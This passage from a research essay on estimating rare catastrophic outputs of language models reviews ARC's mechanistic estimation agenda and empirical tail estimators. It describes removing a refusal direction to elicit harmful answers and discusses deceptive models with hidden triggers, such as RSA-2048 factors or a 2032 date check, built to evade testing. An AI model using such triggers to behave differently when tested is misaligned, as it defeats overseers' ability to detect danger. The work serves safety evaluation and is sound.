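| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. The version that treats token positions separately got worse as the models grew, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

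These figures somewhat overstate how well the estimators would do in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each estimator's raw output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens from the same distribution. Someone estimating the probability of a new kind of catastrophe would have no true probabilities to fit a curve to.

Matolcsi considers the paper a negative result for ARC's agenda because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline, but adds that these first experiments aren't conclusive. That seems a fair reading. The methods that did best have to find inputs that produce the rare output, which ARC hopes to avoid.

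Wu and Hilton still want an alternative for cases where finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible but estimating that output's probability is easy. One example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random, so one can estimate the probability of a chosen output by treating the outputs as random. Their experiment couldn't show the benefit of a method that handles such cases, because random sampling had already produced every target token.

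Developers could also train a model to lower its tail estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, which they already do. An estimator that doesn't need to find failures could offer a new way to make them rarer.

### Quadratic logit decomposition

Logits are a model's output scores, and this method works on the activations from which the model computes them. It has five steps:

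1. Run the model on about 65,000 random inputs and record the 512 final activations for each.
2. Rescale the activations so that all directions vary equally and no two are correlated.
3. Find the shortest vector that would make the model choose the target token. If the activations followed a bell curve, this would be the most likely way for the token to win.
4. Split each recorded set of activations into the part that lies along this vector's direction and the part that covers everything else.
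5. Combine every first part with every second part, including parts from different inputs, and report the fraction of combinations that produce the target token.

The last step turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones without running the model again. It is fast because, for any given second part, the first parts that produce the rare output form a single interval, so a program can sort the first parts and count those in the interval.

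Suppose the token ranks first only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large enough on one input in 30,000. If the parts are independent, the probability is about 10⁻⁹. In 65,000 runs, each part will be large enough about twice, almost certainly on different inputs. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, and the token ranks first in about four of them, so the estimate is also about 10⁻⁹.

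The method works best when both parts contribute equally. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, Wu and Hilton's analysis implies that the method needs roughly 30,000 samples when the parts contribute equally, about 100,000 when one contributes twice as much as the other, and a billion, as many as plain sampling, when only one contributes.

The larger problem is the assumption that the two parts are independent. Rescaling removes correlations between them, but they can still depend on each other in more complicated ways. When Wu and Hilton used many more samples, the estimates improved for a while and then leveled off, still worse than importance sampling. Extra samples would have made up for an uneven split, so they attribute the plateau to the independence assumption.

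The method can count a combination that never occurred, but only if each of its parts did. Pathway B is active on one input in a million, so it has about a 94% chance of being inactive throughout 65,000 runs. The estimate would then be the same as if B didn't exist.

The method may badly undercount even a pathway that does become active. Suppose a pathway is active on one input in 10,000 and makes both parts large, and nothing else makes either part large. The token's true probability is then 10⁻⁴, and it would appear in about seven of the runs. But the method treats the two parts as independent, so it multiplies their probabilities of being large and estimates 10⁻⁸.

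### Making the failure common

Most of the 2026 work uses larger models and whole passages of text. It usually fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model's random choice of words produces the rare output, so a trigger that has to be in the prompt can't contribute to the estimate unless the researchers happened to include it.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues studied five safety-trained models with up to about 14 billion weights. They used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and did not try to jailbreak the models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

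To make harmful answers more common, the researchers partly removed a "refusal direction" from each model's activations, which makes the model less likely to refuse. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones. The researchers then sampled answers from the modified, unsafe model, sometimes switching back to the original after the first few words, and reweighted the answers.

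For most requests, 1,000 of the method's samples gave about the same probability estimate as 10,000 plain samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The only information it needed about the inside of the model was one direction, which the researchers computed from examples of behavior they already recognized.

The comparison left out every request for which plain sampling had found no harmful answer, so it doesn't show how well the method handles rarer harmful answers. For one request, the method estimated the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 at 5 × 10⁻¹², which 10,000 samples can't confirm. The exact wording of a request matters too. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering a question about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but it was 19% for a paraphrase.

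In a 2026 forum post, Pernice and Aranguri described a method that extrapolates from an unsafe model instead of reweighting its answers. They used Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the refusal direction removed. They mixed the two models' scores in a fixed proportion at each word and measured how often the mixture complied with a harmful request. As the original model's share rises, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in roughly a straight line. They extended this line to a 100% share to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

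For example, if the mixture complies 10% of the time when the original model's share is 60%, 1% at 70% and 0.1% at 80%, extending the line to 100% gives a rate of 10⁻⁵ for the original model. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for a failure that happens once in 100,000 tries.

They tested the method on prompts from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, keeping only those the original model never complied with in 100 tries. The task was to predict which of these would get a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 tries. The method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts (complete answers) and also beat importance sampling. But the score measures how well the estimates rank the prompts, so an estimator that made every probability a thousand times too low would get the same score.

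The straight line is also only an observed pattern. Suppose the original model has a second route to a harmful answer, which doesn't depend on refusal and adds one failure in 10,000 at every mixture. At an 80% share, the rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.11%, a change too small to notice in a hundred rollouts. The line would still predict about 10⁻⁵, but the true rate would be about 11 times the prediction.

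### Reaching one in a billion

Yang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that an accurate estimate doesn't require modeling every mechanism in the network. They tested 319 rare events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million weights) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most cases, the event was a particular token appearing somewhere in a passage of 10 to 50 tokens.

A model assigns the target token some probability at each step, even when it doesn't choose that token. The true probability can be estimated by adding up these probabilities over each passage, stopping if the token appears, and averaging the totals over many passages. This works even if the token never appears, so the researchers could check estimates as low as 10⁻⁹. For the rarest tokens, the reference values had an estimated standard error of about 1%.

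The estimates come from sampling an altered copy of the model. Training this copy took 38,400 passages per event, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. After that, 128 passages were enough to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, with 95% of estimates typically within a factor of about 15.

For 50-token passages and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten took about 1,100 passages from the trained copy, compared with about 92 million from plain sampling. Even counting the compute used for training, plain sampling took more than 800 times as much compute as the estimator. A competing method that takes a random walk through passages found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵, even with somewhat more compute.

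Yang and colleagues estimated the probability of rare outputs without tracing circuits or identifying features, but they needed a training signal that rises as the event becomes more likely. Such a signal is easy to write for a single token. When the event was three particular tokens appearing in any order, the best improvement over plain sampling fell to about 11 times, including training. A signal for "the agent secretly sabotages the project" would be much harder to write.

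Liu and colleagues didn't explain the activations that guide their search either. For one event, their estimates ranged from 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, depending on the settings.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues wanted to use a small test to predict how dangerous the worst query in a much larger deployment would be. They didn't need access to the model's activations. For each test query, they measured the probability p that it produces a harmful output, and converted p to the score −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores often rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores.

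Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries produces the harmful output 1% of the time and the tenth riskiest 0.1% of the time. Then −ln p is about 4.6 for the riskiest and 6.9 for the tenth, a ratio of 1.5. If −ln p shrinks by that ratio for every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 should produce the harmful output about 4.6% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%.

They tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, with up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. Forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, although some of the rest were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. The bell curve also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten.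 The shape of the bulk of the data seems to be a poor guide to the tail.

The line can still fail for the same basic reason. If a hidden switch responds to one query in a million, the ten highest scores from 1,000 queries almost certainly won't reflect it. Jones and colleagues warn that their test sets may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set.

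In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated tail probabilities using only prompts and responses. Their main example was a response of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes a lot of computing power. They started with 1,000 random prompts, kept the 10% with the longest responses, and made small changes to those prompts to get a new set whose responses were at least as long as the shortest response kept. They repeated this until enough responses reached 20,000 tokens.

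For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate used 3,700 prompts.

On four test cases with open models, the average estimates fell within the 95% confidence intervals from plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only in the range they could check by plain sampling. Their random prompts do not resemble ordinary use, and changing how they generated the prompts sometimes changed the probability about a hundredfold.

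The method requires intermediate steps toward the failure. A 1,700-token response is a step toward a 20,000-token one, but a model with a backdoor triggered by an exact three-word phrase may behave normally when only two of the words are present. A search that uses only the model's responses would then have no way to tell that it was getting closer to the trigger.

### What each estimator would miss

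All of these estimators replace a mechanism-by-mechanism account with something much cheaper, and each has its own blind spot.

| Estimator | What it used instead of a full account | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Gradients and scores for the target token | A pathway that the search never activates |
| Wu and Hilton, quadratic logit decomposition | Final activations on ordinary inputs, and independence | A pathway that was inactive on all those inputs |
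| Angell and colleagues | A refusal direction from known examples | A route to harm that removing refusal doesn't make more common |
| Pernice and Aranguri | An unsafe version of the model and a straight-line trend | A route whose failures don't follow the trend |
| Yang and colleagues | A training signal for the event | A route that the signal doesn't reward |
| Liu and colleagues | Activations as a measure of progress | A route that shows no progress until the end |
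| Jones and colleagues | The ten riskiest test queries | A switch that no test query activates |
| Eshra and colleagues | A graded measure of how bad a response is | A switch with no intermediate effects |

The studies would therefore probably not have counted a pathway that was never active while they ran, and they couldn't have revealed the omission. Wu and Hilton chose only tokens that had appeared in their 4.3 billion runs. Pernice and Aranguri treated a prompt as safe if the model never complied in 100,000 tries. Yang and colleagues didn't need to sample the target token itself, but they still averaged over sampled passages. If the token becomes likely only after a phrase that appears in one passage in a trillion, their reference value would almost certainly miss it too.

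None of the researchers tried to find out which mechanisms produced the rare outputs in these tests, so some may have come from dedicated rare pathways. If so, the estimators sometimes worked on such pathways. But a good average score over hundreds of tokens doesn't show how well they did on the few that would be hardest to find.

These experiments refute the claim that every useful tail estimate requires fully understanding the model. Yang and colleagues usually estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion to within a factor of about 15, in a model nobody fully understands. The narrower claim about dedicated rare pathways is still open. The 2032 model might be one of the easier cases, because its check for the year could give a search a signal to follow. A switch that shows no sign until its exact trigger appears would give these methods almost no signal.

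## Is covering everything a network has learned the same as reverse engineering it?

If fully reverse engineering a network just means accounting for everything it has learned to compute, then an estimator that represents every learned pathway has done so by definition. ARC more or less accepts this. But the phrase usually also implies that a person ends up knowing what each part of the network does, and that getting there will be as slow as interpretability research has been so far. An account could cover everything without anyone understanding it, but it is much less clear whether producing one would take less work than interpretability research has.

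### What ARC means by "everything"

Until early 2025, ARC expected its explanations to include some facts without explaining them, such as the chess player's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. But if an estimator may take the value of a queen as given, it is hard to see why it may not do the same with "the model tells the truth". A deceptive model tells the truth throughout testing, so an explanation that took its honesty as given would miss the deception ARC wants to find.

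ARC has since dropped the idea. The 2026 comment under Matolcsi's post that contains the words "we explain everything" is by someone who had just come back to ARC, apparently Paul Christiano, who announced a return as executive director in *Returning to ARC*. On the new view, nothing about a game between two chess programs is a brute fact. The value of a queen follows from the rules and from what the two programs compute, so an estimator should be able to deduce how much losing the queen lowers a program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing out games with the same computing power.

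Facts about the outside world are the exception. No analysis of a language model's weights will show why "Obama" follows "Barack", because the reason comes from American history. ARC would learn such facts from data and then deduce the network's behavior from them. "The model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" would not qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model itself and ARC wants a method that favors simple facts.

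ARC then has to decide which facts about the world to learn. The commenter hopes to learn roughly the ones the model learned, by learning whatever is needed to predict the model's training loss. Matolcsi thinks the agenda is most likely to fail here. ARC has mostly put the issue aside until it can explain networks whose inputs come from a simple mathematical procedure.

### One explanation for the whole network

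ARC responds to Matolcsi's capacity allocation objection by no longer choosing which parts of a network to explain. For a network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes for a single explanation, about a trillion numbers long, that helps answer any typical question about the network.

Such an explanation has to fit into that space, and an algorithm has to find it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks it will fit because a network's weights can hold only so much. ARC would consider it an "outrageous coincidence" if the amount of structure in a network were far larger than the network itself and no part of that structure followed from the rest.

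ARC wants to build the explanation alongside the network. In the version of the plan it calls "train and explain", a training algorithm T turns a string of random bits into weights. An explaining algorithm E receives the same bits, follows the training as it happens, and writes the explanation. E may take at most a fixed multiple of the time T takes. If the two take equally long, explaining the network doubles the total computation, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe. Christiano is willing to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

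A network may be easier to understand by watching it train than by studying it once it is finished. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. Mike Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, points out that if a network's weights were scrambled like this, analyzing them would be hopeless. An observer who saw each piece of structure form during training would not have to unscramble anything. In this respect, watching training is the opposite of reverse engineering, which starts from a finished product because the original design isn't available.

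It also creates a practical weakness. Matolcsi asks what would happen if a company told ARC that it no longer trains models from scratch and only refines a base model from 2024. ARC could not have watched that model's early training. As Matolcsi understood it, the plan might then fail unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch.

The explanation also can't cover every question in advance. The commenter allows that a very specific question, one that takes n bits to state, may need about n more bits of explanation. This matters for tail probabilities because the question "how often does the detector flag this model?" includes the whole detector, which may be a large model too. The 2025 formulation treats the model and the detector as one combined network, so the explanation has to cover what both have learned.

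### The details that nobody explains

The explanation leaves the estimator to compute the unstructured detail in a network's behavior. How much that detail matters for a tail probability depends on how many independent chances there are for the rare output. Suppose an explanation establishes that the output depends on only 30 bits of the input, and that each of the roughly 1.07 billion combinations of those bits behaves as if it had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure. We would expect about 1,070 combinations to cause failures, give or take about 33. The estimator can report one in a million without checking any combinations, and it will typically be within about 3% of the true probability.

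If each combination fails with probability one in a billion, the expected number of failing combinations is about one, and there is a 34% chance that there are none. One in a billion is the best available estimate, but the true tail probability may well be zero or twice that. Finding out would require checking most of the billion combinations, which takes at least as much computation as sampling. For a language model with an astronomical number of possible inputs, accidents of this sort should mostly average out. ARC would count a planned catastrophe as learned structure, not as an accident of this sort.

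### The matching sampling principle

An account of "everything" needs some test of whether it is complete. ARC's test is the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that a good enough explanation always lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling with the same computing time. It uses these symbols:

- M is the network's architecture, θ is its weights, and M_θ is the resulting network, with any catastrophe detector already attached, so that its output is a number.
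- c is a context, which is a randomly chosen part of the input that fixes the question, and x is the rest of the input, also random.
- π is the explanation.
- G is the estimator, an algorithm that receives θ, π, c and a tolerance ε.

The principle is that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights θ has an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that for every ε greater than zero,

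E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

Here E_x is an average over x, E_c is an average over contexts, and Var_x is the variance of the output as x varies. The left side is the estimator's average squared error. The right side is the squared error expected from running the network on 1/ε² random inputs for each context. G must also finish within a fixed multiple of the time those runs would take. With ε = 0.001, for example, G must be as accurate as a million samples in about the time a million runs would take.

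The last condition is that G must be mechanistic, which keeps it from simply taking samples.

The contexts block another kind of cheating. Without them, π could be the correct answer, and G could copy it. But π has to be fixed before c is drawn, and there are usually far too many contexts for π to list an answer for each.

### Answering zero

The principle looks like a demanding standard, but it demands surprisingly little of a tail estimate. Suppose there is only one context and the network's output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the tail probability p, and the variance is p(1 − p). An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of p², so it meets the bound if

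p² ≤ ε²p(1 − p), which is the same as p ≤ ε²/(1 + ε²).

For small ε this is almost exactly p ≤ ε², so zero is an acceptable answer whenever the catastrophe would happen, on average, less than about once in the number of runs the estimator has time for.

If p = 10⁻⁹ and the budget is a million runs, the bound allows an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, over thirty times the probability itself. An estimate of zero passes, and so does the 10⁻¹⁵ of the researchers who overlooked pathway B. The bound rules out zero only when the budget reaches about a billion runs, which is also when sampling would begin to find failures. Squared error hardly changes when a tiny probability is wrong by a factor of a million, the same weakness that made average loss a poor guide to rare features.

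The principle does constrain the explanation somewhat, because the same π has to work for every ε. With a budget of many billions of runs, the estimator must get p roughly right, so either π contains the information about B that the estimator needs, or the estimator can find B by itself within that budget. But the principle doesn't require the estimator to use this information at a practical budget.

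Averaging over contexts can loosen the requirement further. Suppose that in half of all contexts the output is a coin flip, and that one context in a billion always leads to the rare output. With a million runs, the bound allows an average squared error of about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. Estimating a probability of zero in the catastrophic context adds only 10⁻⁹ to that average, less than 1% of what the bound allows. A single explanation meant to answer many kinds of questions could therefore be excellent on typical questions but useless for the one that matters.

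### Why ARC expects more than the formula promises

ARC knows that matching sampling would not be enough. It uses that standard because the principle has to hold for every possible network, including ones whose behavior is close to random, where no method can do much better than sampling. Trained networks are far from that worst case, and ARC expects a method that works in the worst case to do much better on them.

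This is plausible because the estimator has to be mechanistic. Suppose a network takes n bits and always outputs 1. Its variance is zero, so the bound allows no error, whatever the budget. A sampler that runs a hundred inputs gets 1 every time and correctly estimates the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator isn't allowed to assume, without an explanation, that the other inputs behave the same way. If it starts from an estimate of 0 for every input, checking the same hundred inputs only raises its estimate of the average to 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero for large n. To match the sampler, it needs an explanation that contains the reason the output is always 1.

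Mechanistic estimation requires an explanation of why a pattern exists, while sampling only shows that it does. That explanation can often be put to further use, as in the example of the three independent one-in-a-million conditions, but sampling doesn't benefit from structure in this way.

This is a reasonable hope, but it has not been proved. Wu and colleagues' results on random networks give it some support, because a method built to compete with sampling on ordinary averages also did well on rare events. But a random network has no learned switches. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that, for networks with even one trained layer of weights, its planned algorithm would probably be very complicated and so might be slower than sampling in practice.

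### What two small networks cost to explain

AlgZoo, the collection that includes the ten-weight network, is the best evidence on how hard it is to account for everything a trained network has learned. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The best-studied ones take in a list of numbers one at a time and are trained to output the position of the second-largest. The numbers are drawn from a standard normal distribution, so there are no facts about the outside world to learn. Networks this small, trained on a task this simple, should be among the easiest to explain.

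The next larger network ARC analyzed has 32 weights and four internal neurons. It reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Going through every case separately, as with the ten-weight network, would take too many checks to count as an explanation. The researchers instead found approximate symmetries in the weights, which let them treat several cases as one. The resulting estimates of the network's accuracy are about as good as sampling with the same amount of compute. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one. The researchers could also build an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

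The 432-weight network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Despite substantial effort, ARC does not fully understand it. Case-by-case analysis fails because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. At 32 bits each, the weights hold fewer than 14,000 bits in total, so an explanation that had to check far more facts than that would be longer than the network.

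The researchers looked for features, as an ordinary interpretability team would, and found some elegant ones. One neuron roughly holds the largest number seen before the latest one (or zero, if all of them were negative). Another holds how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. Three more neurons build on these. One holds how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far, and the other two each track what the largest number would be without one particular earlier entry. Leaving entries out helps find the second-largest number, which is the maximum that remains after the largest is removed.

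Extending the idea, the researchers built a network by hand that computes the maximum with each of the ten entries left out in turn. This network is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons, and the trained network has only 16. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and the researchers could not match them to neurons in the handmade one. They also had no explanation for how the small errors in their approximations add up.

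This result would probably please many interpretability researchers because it identifies real features and suggests a clear algorithm, but it is a poor basis for estimation. Using the handmade network's 99% as an estimate of the trained network's accuracy gives an error of 3.7 percentage points. An estimate from about 33 random runs is typically that close, and one from 10,000 runs, which a laptop can do almost instantly, is within about 0.2 points. The trained network is wrong about once in 21 tries, so this isn't even a tail probability.

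ARC has publicly challenged people to find a mechanistic estimate that matches sampling on this network, and would consider one a major breakthrough. To rule out lucky guesses, entrants can test a method on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights and compare its average error with sampling's.

The only claim of success comes from a contestant in ARC's contest on random networks, who wrote in a comment on *Returning to ARC* that their software completely explains the 432-weight network. According to the contestant, the network errs only when two numbers with neighboring ranks are too close to tell apart. That is plausible, but the code is private, so outsiders cannot check it. The reported accuracy also matches the sampled accuracy to six decimal places. Independent calculations would agree that closely only if the sample had well over a hundred billion runs. The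 other possibility is that both figures come from the same sample, in which case the software sorted observed errors into categories and did not deduce their frequency from the weights.

Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. This sounds more pessimistic than ARC's report on the two smallest networks, presumably because people worked out those explanations by hand, while the plan is for an algorithm to find them. As of late September 2026, ARC had published no further posts on AlgZoo, and its newer results were about random networks and related estimation problems.

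It's debatable how much this failure counts against the plan. It shows that a good human account of a network's main features can leave most of the numerical work undone, even for a network that would fit on a single page. Nobody has built an algorithm that follows the training, so we don't know whether one would fail too. But ARC itself says that networks with a few hundred weights will probably have to become easy to understand before anyone can understand models with billions.

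### Where the two projects differ

ARC's own descriptions differ on whether its work is a form of interpretability. The summary of Hilton's talk presents the matching sampling principle as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but the AlgZoo post accepts the labels "ambitious" and "mechanistic" for ARC's approach and "perhaps not" the label "interpretability". The table compares ARC's plan with the most ambitious kind of reverse engineering, in which people would understand the whole network.

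| | Reverse engineering for people | ARC's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Everything the network computes | All learned structure, with unstructured detail left to computing time |
| Reader | A person | An algorithm |
| Named parts | Features, circuits and familiar algorithms | None required |
| Starting point | Usually the finished network | The whole training process |
| Test of success | People can say what the parts do, and experiments on the parts agree | Estimates are at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time |

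Christiano said that an explanation of a chess program should predict how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. It should also help find positions that break the assumptions behind the program's play. If the program deliberately played badly in certain situations, its estimated chance of winning would drop there. But no output would contain the word "trying", and the explanation could not teach anyone the rules of chess. To get the rules, a person would have to ask a precise question whose answer was the rules.

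A tail estimate needs only the probabilities, so the explanation behind it doesn't need readable parts. But without them, researchers lose a way to check the explanation, since they can test a claim about a named circuit by switching the circuit off. In the Alignment Research Center's plan, the estimator doesn't have to be able to verify the explanation either. The center imagines a training process that tries many random networks and keeps one with an extremely high average output. The explaining algorithm would track this selection but could not concisely prove that the output is high, so it would record that the network is unusual, and the estimator would have to rely on that record. The only assurance would be a guarantee that the whole method is accurate on average over training runs, and nobody yet has such a guarantee for realistic networks.

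An explanation can cover everything a network has learned without giving any understanding of how the network works. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without using any human games. A short program containing the rules, the training method and the random bits would reproduce every weight in the network. In one sense that is a complete account of what AlphaZero learned, but it would not satisfy anyone who wanted to know how the network plays. It would also be a poor explanation for ARC's purposes, because using it would require repeating the training. Winer tentatively suggests a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

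### The odds

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete. Success would mean finding explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, extending the method to networks trained on real-world data, and answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. Counting smaller benefits too, Christiano thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

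The estimate combines two claims. Christiano is confident in the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls spend more time than expected on one side of the table, people who study the simulation can eventually say why, and Christiano thinks neural networks differ from such systems only in complexity. He gives less than even odds to the second claim, that explaining a network's behavior is not much harder than finding it by training. The second claim matters more for the objection, because if explanations exist but finding them took a million times as much work as training, an estimator that needs a complete account would be impractical, even though it is possible in principle.

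Matolcsi doubts both bets. In 2025, Matolcsi put the ambitious plan's chance of success at roughly zero and reported that colleagues at ARC usually said 10–20%. Matolcsi's possible counterexample to the first bet was the Hadamard conjecture, which holds that square grids of +1s and −1s with mutually perpendicular rows exist in every size that is a multiple of four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but ARC had looked for a simple reason and found none. Matolcsi's main complaint about the second bet was that ARC had produced almost no results on such an enormous project.

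These doubts predate the matching sampling principle and the results on random networks. When someone answered them in the 2026 comment, Matolcsi thanked the writer but no longer followed the work closely enough to respond. Christiano thinks that if the plan is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of knowing within six to twelve months. Matolcsi also said in 2025 that a single method that explains several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks would be impressive.

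## Would complete reverse engineering be enough to give the probability?

Even if ARC's plan works and someone has a complete account of what a network has learned, they may still not know p. A rule can be clear even when nobody can count the inputs that satisfy it. The value of p also depends on which inputs the network receives, which can't be determined from the weights.

### A rule that anyone can read

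The Alignment Research Center imagines a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular 3-SAT formula. Such a network is easy to build. Write each variable as 1 for true and 0 for false, and give every clause its own neuron, which outputs

max(0, 1 − number of true parts in the clause).

The neuron for each clause outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. A final neuron outputs max(0, 1 − number of failed clauses), which is 1 only when every clause holds. An output of 1 from this neuron triggers the harmful behavior.

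For a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,500 clauses, the network has 4,501 neurons, and anyone can read from the weights what each one does. Given an input, they can say whether the network will misbehave and, if it won't, which clauses prevent it. The mechanism is fully understood, but the probability of misbehavior, p, is the share of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs that satisfy the formula, and computing that share is infeasible in general.

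Accurately estimating a network's average output is at least NP-hard in general. This means that a quick method for doing it would also give a quick method for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution is quick to check.

How hard it is to estimate p accurately depends on whether the error is absolute or relative. Ten thousand random runs will usually give p to within 0.01, whatever the formula, but estimating p to within a factor of ten is hard when p is tiny. For a formula with 1,000 variables, p is either zero or at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 10⁻³⁰¹. An estimator that is always right to within a factor of ten must return zero in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would also determine whether the formula has a solution, which is the NP-hard problem 3-SAT.

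Estimating p remains hard even if we allow much larger errors. We can add 100 inputs that the formula ignores, plus a switch. With the switch off, the network misbehaves whenever the formula holds. With it on, the network misbehaves on exactly one combination of the other inputs, so p is never zero. The network then has one bad input if the formula has no solution, and over 10³⁰ if it has any. An estimator that could be wrong by a factor of 10¹⁵ in either direction would tell these cases apart and so solve 3-SAT. In the worst case, even separating dangerous models from safe ones is therefore NP-hard.

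This matters only if NP-hard problems have no quick solution. Most researchers believe they don't, but Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971. In late November, Basu and Sabin (2026) still treated the question as open in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*.

On the same day in November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a related conjecture that had long been considered a warm-up for this one (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The related conjecture concerns the permanent of a square grid of numbers. The permanent is the sum of the products from every possible way of choosing one number from each row so that no two share a column. If the rows are 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, there are six choices and the permanent is 450.

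We can read a rule and still know very little about whether its total is feasible to compute. The permanent of a grid of 0s and 1s is an example. It counts the ways to choose one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, so that every chosen entry is 1. We know the rule and every entry, but a 30-by-30 grid has more than 10³² possible choices. The proofs show that a method that only adds and multiplies needs a number of steps that grows faster than any power of the grid's size. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, points out that a program working on individual bits might still do better. The determinant, which is the same sum with half of the products subtracted, can be computed quickly.

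These are worst cases, and there is no obvious reason for an ordinary trained network to contain such a formula. But a deceptive model would benefit from a trigger that is hard to analyze.

### The reasonable guess

ARC gives the example of a function that is either 0 everywhere or 1 on a single input out of N, and thinks that a suitable way of generating 3-SAT formulas would produce functions like this. The two cases are equally likely, so when the exact answer is out of reach, the sensible estimate of the probability that the function outputs 1 on a random input is 1/(2N), the average of 0 and 1/N. An exact account of the function would give either 0 or 1/N instead.

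The guess of 1/(2N) still has a lower average squared error than the alternatives. Its error is 1/(4N²), half the error from always answering zero. Suppose a company deploys 1,000 such functions. About 500 of them will have a bad input, so their true probabilities add up to about 500/N, and the 1,000 estimates also add up to 500/N. The company could predict its total number of failures quite well without having the right probability for any one function.

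The even odds behind this estimate describe how the supplier chose the function, not the function itself. If the supplier had put a bad input in only one function out of ten, the sensible estimate for the same function would be 1/(10N).

### A trigger that testers cannot produce

Sometimes p is negligible on every distribution that testers can construct, but the model could still behave dangerously. The clearest case is the model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, even though its mechanism is just a multiplication and a comparison.

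Hilton's 2032 model is far easier to test than the RSA-2048 case. If its three details each have a thousand plausible values, random draws get all of them right once in a billion tries. With RSA-2048, testers can't do much better than guessing primes unless they already know something about the factors. The Alignment Research Center points out that a uniform distribution over all inputs is certain to include any input that triggers a catastrophe. It would include the RSA-2048 trigger too, but with a probability far too small to be useful.

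Computers may eventually be powerful enough to find the factors, which could then become public and appear in a prompt on any day. The chance of that depends on progress in computing, not on the weights. ARC also suggests a less mathematical version, in which the model uses "arcane sociological principles" to predict what the future will look like and waits for the prediction to come true.

For this model, reverse engineering is much more useful than a tail estimate. An engineer who has found the comparison can force it to return a match, watch what the model does, and remove the branch, all without learning the factors. The engineer still wouldn't know the probability of a catastrophe in deployment, but could reject the model without it.

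### Correlations in the inputs

Matolcsi gives an example in which the computation is easy and the data is the problem. Suppose analysis of a model shows that it behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, all at once. In 10,000 sampled prompts, each property appears twice. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is

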